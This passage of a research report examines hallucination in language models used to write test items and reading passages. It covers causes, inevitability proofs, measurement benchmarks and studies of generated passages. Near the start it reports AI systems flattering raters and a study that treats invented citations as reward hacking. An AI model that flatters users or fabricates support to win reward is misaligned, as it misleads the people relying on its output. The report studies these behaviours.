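*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists training on human ratings as a separate cause of hallucination. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and the paper cites a study that found the resulting flattery in five deployed assistants. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training produces overconfident models because benchmarks score uncertainty as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite evidence that it also makes models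 less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with further-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the trained versions. Asking for citations raised the rate in the trained versions, and this effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the base models. Part of the effect may come from the request for a longer answer. Compared with a prompt that asked only for length, asking for citations still had an additional effect of 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the preregistered one.

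These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported, but they do not prove it. Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be greatest where invention was most tempting, but it was not. The models may have learned to follow instructions, including ones they could follow only by making things up. They were also fairly small, so the percentages do not carry over to the leading models. The finding about the prompt matters more to test developers than the cause, because they write the prompts.

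### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the more sweeping claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their argument uses the theory of computation and does not depend on training data or scoring.

One proof that language models must hallucinate assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f, and counts a model as hallucinating if it fails to match f on some question. All the models in some class can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If f is defined so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on, then every model is wrong about at least one question. If f's answer to each question sᵢ instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then every model is wrong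 about infinitely many questions. A single model counts as a list of one, so for any model there is some f on which it fails. A model cannot eliminate hallucination by checking its own answers, because the model and its checks together are still one program, to which the same proof applies.

The proof is sound, but f is an artificial function, built from the models' own answers to contradict them. The proof does not show that any model must be wrong about Curie, or about anything else a school would test. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely. Suppose people ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, users would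 see a failure less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, provided the developer knows roughly how long the inputs will be, and they conclude that the errors people actually encounter come from the data or the algorithms.

However, a model may need a great many examples. Mohsin and colleagues argue that it must memorise unrelated facts one by one, so the number of examples it needs grows at least as fast as the number of facts. Those examples may not exist for one-off facts.

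The other reply is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which returns "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, says hallucinations are not inevitable for the same reason. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts any reply other than the one correct answer as a failure. Nobody disputes that a model which must answer every question will get some wrong, so much of the disagreement is about whether a useful model may decline.

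### What a request for test items demands

None of these studies had models write test items, so applying their findings to item writing requires inference. A typical request asks for a passage, a stem, four options, a key and an explanation. It calls for specific facts, since a year or a name makes an easy question with one right answer. It also calls for a confident-sounding explanation and rarely includes instructions for when the model is uncertain.

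Writing test items resembles taking a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers. An item with a wrong answer key looks more successful than one with no key, at least until someone checks the key. If requests for explanations work like requests for citations, asking a model to support the key with a quotation or reference will lead it to invent more of them.

A benchmark sets the questions a model must answer, but a model asked to write "ten questions on Marie Curie" can choose the best-known facts, which it is most likely to get right. This advantage shrinks when a teacher asks for forty questions on Curie, or ten on the history of one town, because such requests push the model towards facts that appear rarely in its training data.

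Multiple-choice items require more judgements than ordinary answers because the key must be right and every distractor must be wrong. A small error rate per option therefore becomes a larger one per item. For example, if a model is right about each option 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 8% of four-option items (1 − 0.98⁴) will have a fault.

A test developer can tell the model to leave out any item if it is not sure of the key. According to Kalai and colleagues, models abstain more when the prompt states a higher confidence threshold, but they still answer too often and so get negative scores when the penalty for wrong answers is high. The smaller models in Naboulsi's study almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

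### What remains when the model has a source

Many test developers give the model a textbook chapter or lecture notes to work from. The model can then copy a date it never learned, which largely removes the problem of rare facts for anything the source states. The inevitability theorem no longer applies either, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because the model has information from outside its training.

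A model given a source is still under pressure to answer. If the source lacks what a test item needs, the request still calls for an answer key, and Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. The model could also keep writing answers that only look well supported. Naboulsi cites error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering. Those tools are no longer new, but they had access to the relevant documents.

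Reasoning errors also persist when a model is given a source, because the source supplies facts but not the steps between them. The Drexel model had the lecture notes both when it wrote its faulty question about rows and columns and when it invented "arr.rank". Distractors and explanations often need facts that the source leaves out, so the model relies on what it learned in training, which has gaps.

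Finally, the source may be wrong, and an answer key that matches it then repeats the error, as in the Curie item. The risk is higher when a model writes the passage from memory and then writes the items from that passage.

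## How hallucination in language models is measured

Every method of measuring hallucination compares a model's output with something else, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia, a source text, further output from the same model or a reader's impression. Older automatic scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so "Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1912" scores almost as well as the same sentence with the correct year. In *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 papers on fact-checking and concluded that neither these scores nor newer ones that compare meanings measure factual correctness.

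### Questions without a source

In the most direct test, a model answers factual questions without documents or a search engine, and a grader compares its answers with a key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a benchmark built at the testing company Artificial Analysis, also lets the model decline to answer. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, rewrote or dropped ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models.

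The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then puts each answer in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 in the units requested. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

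accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The index runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest. Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions and no partially correct answers:

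| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Declined | 20 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 20/40 = 50% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Index | 40 | 34 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 20% | 6% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 25% | 13% |

At a penalty of one point per wrong answer, model A has the higher index, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as model B. This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. At a penalty of 3 points, model A gets 60 − 3 × 20 = 0 and model B gets 40 − 3 × 6 = 22. The two tie at a penalty of about 1.4, so model B is the better choice if a test developer thinks that a miskeyed item does twice as much harm as a sound item does good.

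The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose model B correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 60 right, 6 wrong and 34 declined, so its rate rises from 10% to 15% with no new errors. A model that can answer few questions can also get a very low rate by declining the rest. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the index. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 they tested.

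The method also depends on the accuracy of its answer key. Software wrote these questions and answers, so the answers to some questions could be wrong, and a model that answered one of those questions correctly would lose a point.

### Scores in late 2026

The highest index in the 2025 paper was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. Scores have since risen considerably. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

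Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows a different leader on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. The figures marked "about" in the table are missing from these lists and were calculated from the formulas.

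| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but also gives over four times as many wrong answers, despite a prompt to decline when unsure. Its predecessor showed the same tendency. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score in June to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations. It also reported that an older model, Opus 4.8, took over on 9% of the questions, so a published score may be for a service that combines two models.

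There is little sign that developers have inflated their scores by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones. The questions are deliberately hard, so 22% is not the rate at which Fable 5.1 would get ordinary school facts wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

A reading passage contains many facts, so a single verdict on the whole text gives little information. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split a text into short claims that each state one fact. It then checks each claim against a reference such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the reference supports. For example, a sentence about Marie Curie might read, "She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 and her second in 1912." It contains two claims, and the second is false, so the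 sentence scores 50%.

FActScore covers only biographies, as Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, point out. LongWiki, a later test that belongs to HalluLens, applies the same idea to long answers on subjects from Wikipedia. A model could get a perfect share by writing one safe sentence, so LongWiki also rewards the amount of correct information:

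precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / 32, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A passage that makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.56 and a score of 0.69. A longer passage that makes 40 claims, 32 of them supported, scores 0.89. This ranking may suit someone who wants a thorough answer from a chatbot, but a test developer would usually prefer the shorter passage because it has two unsupported claims instead of eight.

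Claim checking works only where a good reference exists. A true statement about a village school counts as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Splitting a text into claims also discards the connections between them, so a passage that describes two events correctly but wrongly presents one as the cause of the other may pass. The result also depends on the judge. When Agnimo and colleagues changed the model that judged LongWiki answers, the new judge labelled fewer of them as hallucinated, but the ranking of the answers stayed much the same. The percentage from such a test is therefore less dependable than the ranking.

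### Comparing each sentence with a source

When a model writes from a source, a program can test whether the source entails each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. The program takes the source and the sentence together and scores how well the source supports the sentence. Developers have trained small models such as AlignScore and HHEM for this task, and large language models can do it from a prompt. The program checks the sentence only against the source, not against real-world facts, so a sentence that repeats the wrong year from the faulty Curie passage passes.

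Vectara, a company whose products answer questions from a customer's documents, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarise. In the latest version of its benchmark, Vectara asks each model to summarise articles from a private collection and reports how often the summaries contain hallucinations. It excludes refusals from this rate and reports the share of articles answered separately.

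The judge is the weak point in measuring hallucination because, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), trained detectors and general language models both still struggle to identify hallucinations. Their paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describes the Vectara leaderboard and a method called FaithJudge, which is meant to improve the judging. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and then answers from them.) FaithJudge gives the judging model several other responses to the same source, with errors marked by people, before it judges a new one. By this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.26% and GPT-4o had a rate of 15.85%, though newer models have since replaced both.

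Even a fairly accurate detector can greatly overestimate the hallucination rate when hallucinations are rare. The detector that Xu and colleagues trained correctly classified 89.1% of the texts in their test set, half of which contained a hallucination. Suppose a detector is that accurate both on texts with hallucinations and on texts without them, and it checks 1,000 texts, of which 20 contain a hallucination. It would catch about 18 of those 20 but also wrongly flag about 107 of the others. Counting the flags would give a rate of 12.5% instead of 2%.

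### Asking the same question several times

Some methods need no reference at all. They rest on the idea that a model which knows a fact will give it every time, while a guess will vary. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, has the model answer the same prompt several times and checks whether the other answers support each sentence of the original one. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same year, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1911" and "in the year 1911" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, it is

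semantic entropy = −(the sum, over all groups, of p × log p)

where p is the share of answers in a group. If a model says 1911 in all ten attempts, the result is 0. If it says 1911 six times and 1912 four times, the result is 0.67. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would score 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

Ten answers of 1912 would also score 0. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that these methods detect inconsistency, so they miss errors that a model makes consistently. This is a serious gap for tests, because a model is likely to repeat a popular misconception consistently.

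Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. The methods use repeated answers, the probabilities of the words, the model's internal activity or its own rating of its answer. The study covered four tasks. Three came from HalluLens and involved short questions, long answers, and questions about things that do not exist, where the model should decline to answer. For the fourth, RAGTruth, people marked unsupported passages in texts written from a source. The researchers measured how often each method gave a bad response a higher uncertainty score than a good one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

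No method was reliable on every task. Most did moderately or very well on short questions, but many were close to chance on RAGTruth. A method's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 for a given model. For one of the three models, response length was the best signal on RAGTruth, with a score of 0.75. Of that model's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth contained hallucinations.

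The models were small and old because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of responses. The pattern still suggests that repeated sampling is more promising for a question with a short factual answer than for a passage that must follow a source.

### Human annotators

Researchers usually test automatic methods against human judgement, so errors in that judgement carry over to the methods. Annotators read a text, often alongside a reference, and mark the words that are false or unsupported. Researchers then check whether the annotators mark the same words.

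Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Two people who each flag one sentence in ten at random will agree on 82% of sentences (0.9² + 0.1²), nearly always because neither flagged it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, and agreement of 91% gives 0.5.

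Xu and colleagues had two experts judge whether each planted error in their test set was of the intended type and met other criteria. The experts agreed 80.56% of the time, a figure not corrected for chance. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues recruited five annotators each for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The annotators received a Wikipedia article and a text in which GPT-4 had planted errors, and marked the errors they found. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was higher on which words were hallucinated than on the type of hallucination. On average, they agreed more with GPT-4's record of the planted errors than with one another. They thought about 40% of the errors they marked were likely or very likely to fool a reader.

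Annotation is expensive, and annotators can miss errors outside their own knowledge. Giving them a reference helps, but only with facts that the reference covers.

### Questionnaires on perceived reliability

The System Hallucination Scale asks users how reliable a chatbot seemed. It has ten statements on five aspects: factual accuracy, sources, logic, how easy it is to recognise false information, and how well the model responds to correction. Each aspect has a favourable statement and an unfavourable one, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for an aspect is

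s = (rating of favourable statement − rating of unfavourable statement) / 4

Someone who agrees that the response was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the model often made things up (−2) gives a score of (1 − (−2))/4 = 0.75. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five aspects and runs from −1 to +1.

In late 2025, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots. They asked about things they knew or could easily check, and they asked trick questions, such as one about the career of an invented chemist. The average score was 0.24, with 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.09 for the ease of recognising false information. In 43.8% of the ratings, users agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way.

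Nobody checked how many of the answers were false, so these figures measure users' impressions. A convincing chatbot could score well because users can't report errors they don't notice. The researchers propose comparing the scale with claim-by-claim checks, and say it should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.2. Until they make that comparison, a high score from teachers would show that the teachers trust a model's items, but not whether the items are correct.

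### Why rankings differ

Benchmarks report "hallucination rates" that count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong answers | questions without a correct answer |
| FActScore | supported claims | all claims in the text |
| Vectara's hallucination rate | summaries with hallucinations | summaries written |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' rate | hallucinated tokens | all tokens |

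The tasks also call for different abilities. A model does well on AA-Omniscience if it has learned many facts and declines the questions it can't answer, whereas Vectara's benchmark requires it to stick to the article it is given. Extensive knowledge could be a disadvantage on Vectara's benchmark, since a true fact that the article doesn't mention counts against the model. Declining to answer lowers the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate.

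When a measure counts the responses that contain any hallucination, longer responses tend to score worse because they have more places for an error. Measuring errors per claim or per token largely corrects for length.

Finally, organisations combine results in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of a model's overall score on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding hallucination, so a model that guesses more can gain overall if enough of its guesses are right. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's overall ranking did not reliably predict its knowledge or its hallucination rate. Someone choosing a model to write test items therefore needs the separate figures for knowledge and hallucination.

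### Differences between languages

Language tests need passages in languages other than English, but the benchmarks provide less information about those languages. Artificial Analysis bases its overall ranking on tests in English. It compares 16 languages separately, using multiple-choice questions scored only as right or wrong, so the results do not show how often a model would decline to answer.

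Obaid ul Islam and colleagues made estimates for 30 languages. They had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles, put them to eleven small open models and used a detector to find hallucinated tokens in the long answers. To allow for the detector's mistakes, they calculated

hallucination rate = (precision × tokens flagged) / (recall × all tokens)

A hallucination detector's precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. If a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, about 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Those 600 are 75% of all hallucinated tokens, so the estimated total is 600/0.75 = 800, or 8% of the text.

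Across the 30 languages, hallucination rates ranged from 5.83% of tokens in Sindhi to 16.81% in Hebrew. Sindhi's low rate is surprising because the language has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles and the models had probably seen little of it. The researchers found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of text available online. Models wrote longer answers in languages they knew better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but not at a higher rate. Rates were generally higher for smaller models than for larger ones, and higher for models that officially support more languages than for those that support fewer.

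The difference between Hebrew and Sindhi is less certain than it looks from the decimals. Human annotators checked only the five languages named earlier, which include neither Hebrew nor Sindhi. For the other languages, the researchers estimated precision and recall from errors that GPT-4 planted. In the five checked languages, these estimates correlated strongly (0.83) with estimates from human labels. The correction also relies on precision, which depends on how common errors are, and the researchers measured it on texts with errors added on purpose. If errors are rarer in ordinary answers, the true precision is lower and the formula gives too high a rate.

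For a language test, it is safest to assume that a hallucination rate measured in English does not carry over to another language. How widely a language is spoken is also not a reliable guide to the risk. The study used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so its percentages do not apply to the leading models of 2026.

### From a published rate to a share of faulty items

No formula converts a published hallucination rate into the number of faulty items a test developer should expect per hundred. If a model writes 100 passages of 12 claims each and 98% of the claims are true, 24 claims are false. Those errors could be spread across 24 passages, or they could all fall in as few as two if they cluster in passages on obscure subjects. The number of faulty items also depends on whether the items ask about the false claims.

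Benchmark conditions also differ from those of test writing. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions and an instruction to decline when unsure, while a typical request for test items includes neither. A faithfulness benchmark based on summaries is closer to the task when a teacher supplies a textbook chapter, but summarizing doesn't involve inventing plausible wrong options.

These methods also cannot detect some faults, such as a distractor that is true, as radium is in the item about Curie's discoveries.

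Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks with a stricter rule: a piece of work gets no credit if it contains any material hallucination, however good the rest is. This rule suits test items better, because an item with the wrong answer key is useless even if every sentence of its passage is true. To apply such a rule to test material, developers need measures designed for items, and they need to try those measures on items written with the prompts and sources they will use.

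## False statements in generated reading passages

Researchers developing material for PIRLS, the international reading survey, used GPT-3 to write a passage about bees for ten-year-olds. *Automated Reading Passage Generation with OpenAI's Large Language Model* includes their prompts. The prompt for this passage asked for an informative story about bees, with sections on their bodies, honey, social life and importance to the ecosystem, and included a passage about ants from an earlier PIRLS test as an example. Giving the model one example is called one-shot prompting, while zero-shot prompting gives it only the instructions.

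The model can write a different passage each time, so developers generate many and choose among them. The PIRLS researchers generated 160 versions of a passage and estimated how hard each was to read from its word frequencies and sentence lengths. They considered only those close in difficulty to the original, and human editors then corrected the ones they selected. The researchers did not consider accuracy before the editing step, and the difficulty estimates could not reveal errors such as the wrong number of eggs for a queen bee.

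In 2022, *The interactive reading task* described a larger project for the Duolingo English Test. The developers gave GPT-3 a topic and three to five sample texts of one kind (news, expository or narrative), and generated over 14,000 passages. Software removed passages that were too long or too short, were repetitive, or contained offensive words. As a rough test of coherence, it also removed any passage with a sentence that the model rated as very improbable. That filter may have caught some absurd statements, but the model can rate a wrong year in an ordinary sentence as about as probable as the right one.

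### Where the inventions come from

These prompts supply a topic but no facts. Each of Duolingo's news passages started from one of 45 categories of news article, with no event specified, so the model had to draw one from its training data or make one up. Drackert, Horbach and Peters (2025), in *How good are LLMs in generating input texts for reading tasks*, had GPT-4 write passages for TestDaF, a German exam for university applicants. They asked for a report about a scientific study, with many details, but did not say which study. An expert who checked the 30 passages found no blatantly false information, but some of the references to studies were made up.

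A model that imitates a sample may also imitate its kinds of detail. If the sample quotes an expert or gives a statistic, the new passage is likely to include a quotation or statistic too, whether or not the model can reproduce a real one. In the PIRLS study, GPT-3 was especially prone to errors in figures, such as the average rainfall in the Amazon and the number of eggs a queen bee lays. The finished passage on the Amazon ends with a letter to the reader that GPT-3 wrote and signed "The Amazon Research Team", supposedly scientists working in the rainforest.

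Contradictions can arise when a model writes a passage in pieces. GPT-3 tended to end its stories too early, so the PIRLS researchers fed the unfinished text back into the model and prompted it to continue. A mistake in an early part then becomes input for later ones, and the model may also drop or change details it wrote earlier. Editing can also introduce a contradiction, for example when an editor corrects a false figure in the second paragraph but misses it in the fifth.

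One of Drackert and colleagues' criteria for a good passage is that its content should not be common knowledge. This criterion stops people from answering without reading, but it also pushes the model towards facts that are rare in its training data, where Kalai and colleagues expect the most errors. Reviewers are also less likely to know such facts.

### What the reviewers checked

In Luxembourg, Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2025), in *Evaluating AI-generated vs. human-written reading comprehension passages*, had readers rate German passages like those in the national school tests. GPT-4 had written some and a professional test writer the others. The four studies treated factual accuracy very differently.

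| Study | Model | Generated passages reviewed | Check on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The interactive reading task* | GPT-3 | 789 | none described |
| *Automated Reading Passage Generation with OpenAI's Large Language Model* | GPT-3 | 3 finished passages | editors corrected errors before the ratings |
| Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner | GPT-4 | 4 | readers' impressions of "correctness" |
| Drackert and colleagues | GPT-4 | 30 | one expert checked the content |

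Duolingo had 18 reviewers, and each passage went through at least three content reviews and two fairness reviews. The content reviewers considered whether a passage was cohesive, clear and logically consistent, so they had reason to notice contradictions, but the description of their task does not mention factual accuracy. All the reviews of a passage and its questions took about 15 minutes, or three minutes each if there were five, which left little time to look anything up. The reviewers kept 454 of the 789 passages, which then appeared in nearly 200,000 practice sessions over three weeks. As Drackert and colleagues point out, the study does not report why the other passages were rejected, so the number of those that contained false statements is unknown.

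The PIRLS study did include a factual check. In *Generating Reading Assessment Passages Using a Large Language Model*, a shorter account of the same work, Bezirhan and von Davier report that three editors reviewed the selected passages for grammar, coherence and accuracy. The study also had 150 people who worked in education rate the generated passages and the PIRLS originals, with 50 people for each pair. For the bees passage, 84% agreed that it was coherent, compared with 94% for the original about ants. On engagement, the generated story "Coco the Rabbit" scored 94% and its human-written counterpart 74%. The raters saw the generated passages only after the editors had corrected them, and none of the five statements they rated was about factual accuracy. The researchers do not report how many corrections the editors made.

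The editors also missed errors. The finished Amazon passage describes the rainforest as "producing much of Earth's oxygen", a popular misconception, since the forest uses up nearly all the oxygen it makes. It also gives the average rainfall as 300 centimetres a year, although the usual estimates for the whole basin are a little over 200. The oxygen claim is harder to catch, because an editor who shares the misconception has no reason to look it up. Bezirhan and von Davier call fact-checking imperative.

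In Luxembourg, the four texts generated by GPT-4 were left unedited so that readers would see any errors. The 89 readers, 34 of whom had experience in teaching or test development, did not know who or what had written each text. They rated the texts from 1 to 5 on fifteen statements. The average rating for correctness was about 4.5 for both stories and informative texts, with no significant difference between generated and human-written texts.

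These ratings are weak evidence of factual accuracy because they record impressions, as scores on the System Hallucination Scale do. The whole survey took about a quarter of an hour for six texts, and readers could rely only on their own knowledge. The researchers interpret the ratings as a sign of good grammar and spelling. In a discussion before the survey, one of the test developers warned that when the wording looks good, "it's tempting to trust it". Readers also could not single out the generated texts for closer attention, because fewer than half correctly identified the source of any given text.

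The TestDaF result is more informative because an expert checked the facts, but the passages contained relatively few facts to check. They had about half the proportion of names in the human-written passages, and fewer numbers. Two other reviewers, who did not know that a model had written half of their texts, also found fewer examples in the generated ones. A vague passage contains few false facts, but it is also a poor basis for ten multiple-choice items. Drackert and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model for more details and examples, which would produce more of the specific claims that models tend to invent.

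None of the four studies counted false statements per passage, so they cannot provide an error rate. Current models also have far more factual knowledge than GPT-3 or GPT-4 had, and would probably describe a queen bee's eggs correctly. But the reviews would have the same weakness with any model, because people who judge only whether a passage reads well will miss false statements that are well written.

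### Whether a false fact harms a reading test

A test developer could reply that a reading test does not need true passages. It measures whether people can extract meaning from a text, and the text determines which answers are right. The ghost who apologises to a rabbit in "Coco the Rabbit" does not make the story a worse test of reading. In Duolingo's comprehension questions, test takers highlight the answer in the passage, and the task is the same whether or not the passage is true.

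Invented content even has an advantage in test items, because nobody can know it beforehand. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, examined items on German news texts that people could answer without reading the texts, mainly because the items asked about well-known things in the real world.

False facts in a passage can disadvantage readers who know the truth. Suppose the editors had missed an error in the bees passage, and it said that a queen can lay 200 eggs a day instead of 2,000. An item asks how many eggs a queen can lay in a day, the key is 200, and 2,000 is among the distractors. A beekeeper's daughter who knows the real figure has to decide whether to answer from the passage or from what she knows. The words "according to the passage" would help, but a ten-year-old may not know how strictly to take them. Even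 if she chooses 200, she may have lost time deciding.

The comparison with fiction does not answer this objection, because an informational text is meant to describe the real world. PIRLS uses such texts to test whether children can acquire and use information. Someone reading for that purpose should notice when a claim conflicts with what they know, so the girl loses marks for reading the passage as intended. Children who don't know the right figure may also end up believing the wrong one.

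False statements also raise a question of fairness. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, investigated whether items that people can answer without the passage are a source of cultural bias. Children who celebrate a festival at home may have an advantage if a passage describes it correctly and a disadvantage if it doesn't. In both cases, their scores partly reflect what they knew before reading.

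Contradictions within a passage are harmful on either view, even in a story. In the Amazon passage, the wet season runs from October to May. If a later paragraph described July as the wettest month, an item asking when most of the rain falls would have two answers or none, and readers could not tell from the text which was right.

The defence of false passages therefore holds for consistent fiction. As far as scores are concerned, it also holds for a false statement in an informational passage if no item depends on the statement and no reader recognises it as false. If some readers do recognise it, experiments are needed to measure its effect on scores.

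### Answering without the passage

Researchers already have a method for finding out how much an item depends on its passage. They give people the items without the passage, then with it, and compare the results. Säuberli and Clematide call the share of correct answers without the text guessability and the share with the text answerability. The difference is

text informativity = answerability − guessability

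If 40% of people answer an item correctly without the passage and 90% with it, the item's text informativity is 0.5. If 85% answer correctly without the passage, text informativity is only 0.05, and the item mostly measures what people already knew.

Säuberli and Clematide tried this on items for simplified news articles for learners of German. Some items came from the articles' publisher, and GPT-4 and Llama 2, an older Meta model, generated the rest. Six German speakers marked each answer option as true or false, first by guessing without the article and then with the article in front of them. The researchers also had GPT-4 take the test in place of the German speakers.

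| Source of the items | Text informativity, people | Text informativity, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The difference between the publisher's items and GPT-4's is well within the margin of error. GPT-4's items were easier to answer with the article but also easier to guess without it. The six readers rated more answerable items higher in quality, but their ratings had no clear relationship with guessability. Reviewers who have the passage in front of them may not notice that an item can be answered without it.

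*Not Read, but Nevertheless Solved?* (Sparfeldt, Kimmel and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments on whether people could solve PIRLS items without reading the passages. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* describes a cheaper version that replaces the test takers with a language model, tried on 79 items from 12 PIRLS passages. It recommends such checks as a routine part of test development. A model can draw on far more background knowledge than a ten-year-old, so its results will overestimate how many children could guess the answers. But if it chooses 2,000 eggs with high confidence when the keyed answer is 200, the developer has a reason to check the passage.

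### Comparing readers who know with readers who don't

A developer cannot tell from text informativity alone whether a false fact does harm, and the measure may even make the item look better. To measure the harm, the developer could prepare three versions of the bees passage. The first gives the true figure of 2,000 eggs, the second gives the false figure of 200, and the third is a story about an imaginary insect that lays 200 eggs, so nobody can know the answer in advance. The following percentages of correct answers are invented to illustrate possible results.

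| Version | Children who know about bees: without passage | With passage | Other children: without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, 2,000 eggs | 90 | 95 | 25 | 85 |
| False, 200 eggs | 5 | 70 | 25 | 85 |
| Imaginary insect, 200 eggs | 25 | 85 | 25 | 85 |

Among children who know about bees, text informativity is 5 points for the true passage and 65 for the false one, the highest of the three passages. Yet these children score lowest after reading the false passage, 25 points below their score with the true one. The passage about an imaginary insect helps to explain this gap. The children lose 10 points because they can no longer answer from memory, and the other 15 because the false passage conflicts with what they know.

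The comparison works only if the groups are otherwise alike. Children who know a lot about bees may also read more, so the developer needs scores on other passages to allow for differences in reading ability. The developer should assign the two versions at random. A short quiz some weeks earlier, with the bee question among others, would show which children know the answer without drawing attention to it. Afterwards, the developer should give the correct figure to the children who read the false version.

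None of the four studies of generated passages made this comparison. The PIRLS researchers did not test their passages on children, and Duolingo's pilot did not record what test takers knew about the topics. An ordinary trial of the items could easily miss the effect. If one child in ten knows about bees, the percentages above give an overall score of 86% for the true passage and 83.5% for the false one, too small a difference to make anyone suspicious. The experiment would also need about 1,000 children per version to include 100 who know the answer. It would be worth doing to settle how much false facts matter in general, but for a single passage, looking up the number of eggs is much easier.

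## False statements in generated questions and answer keys

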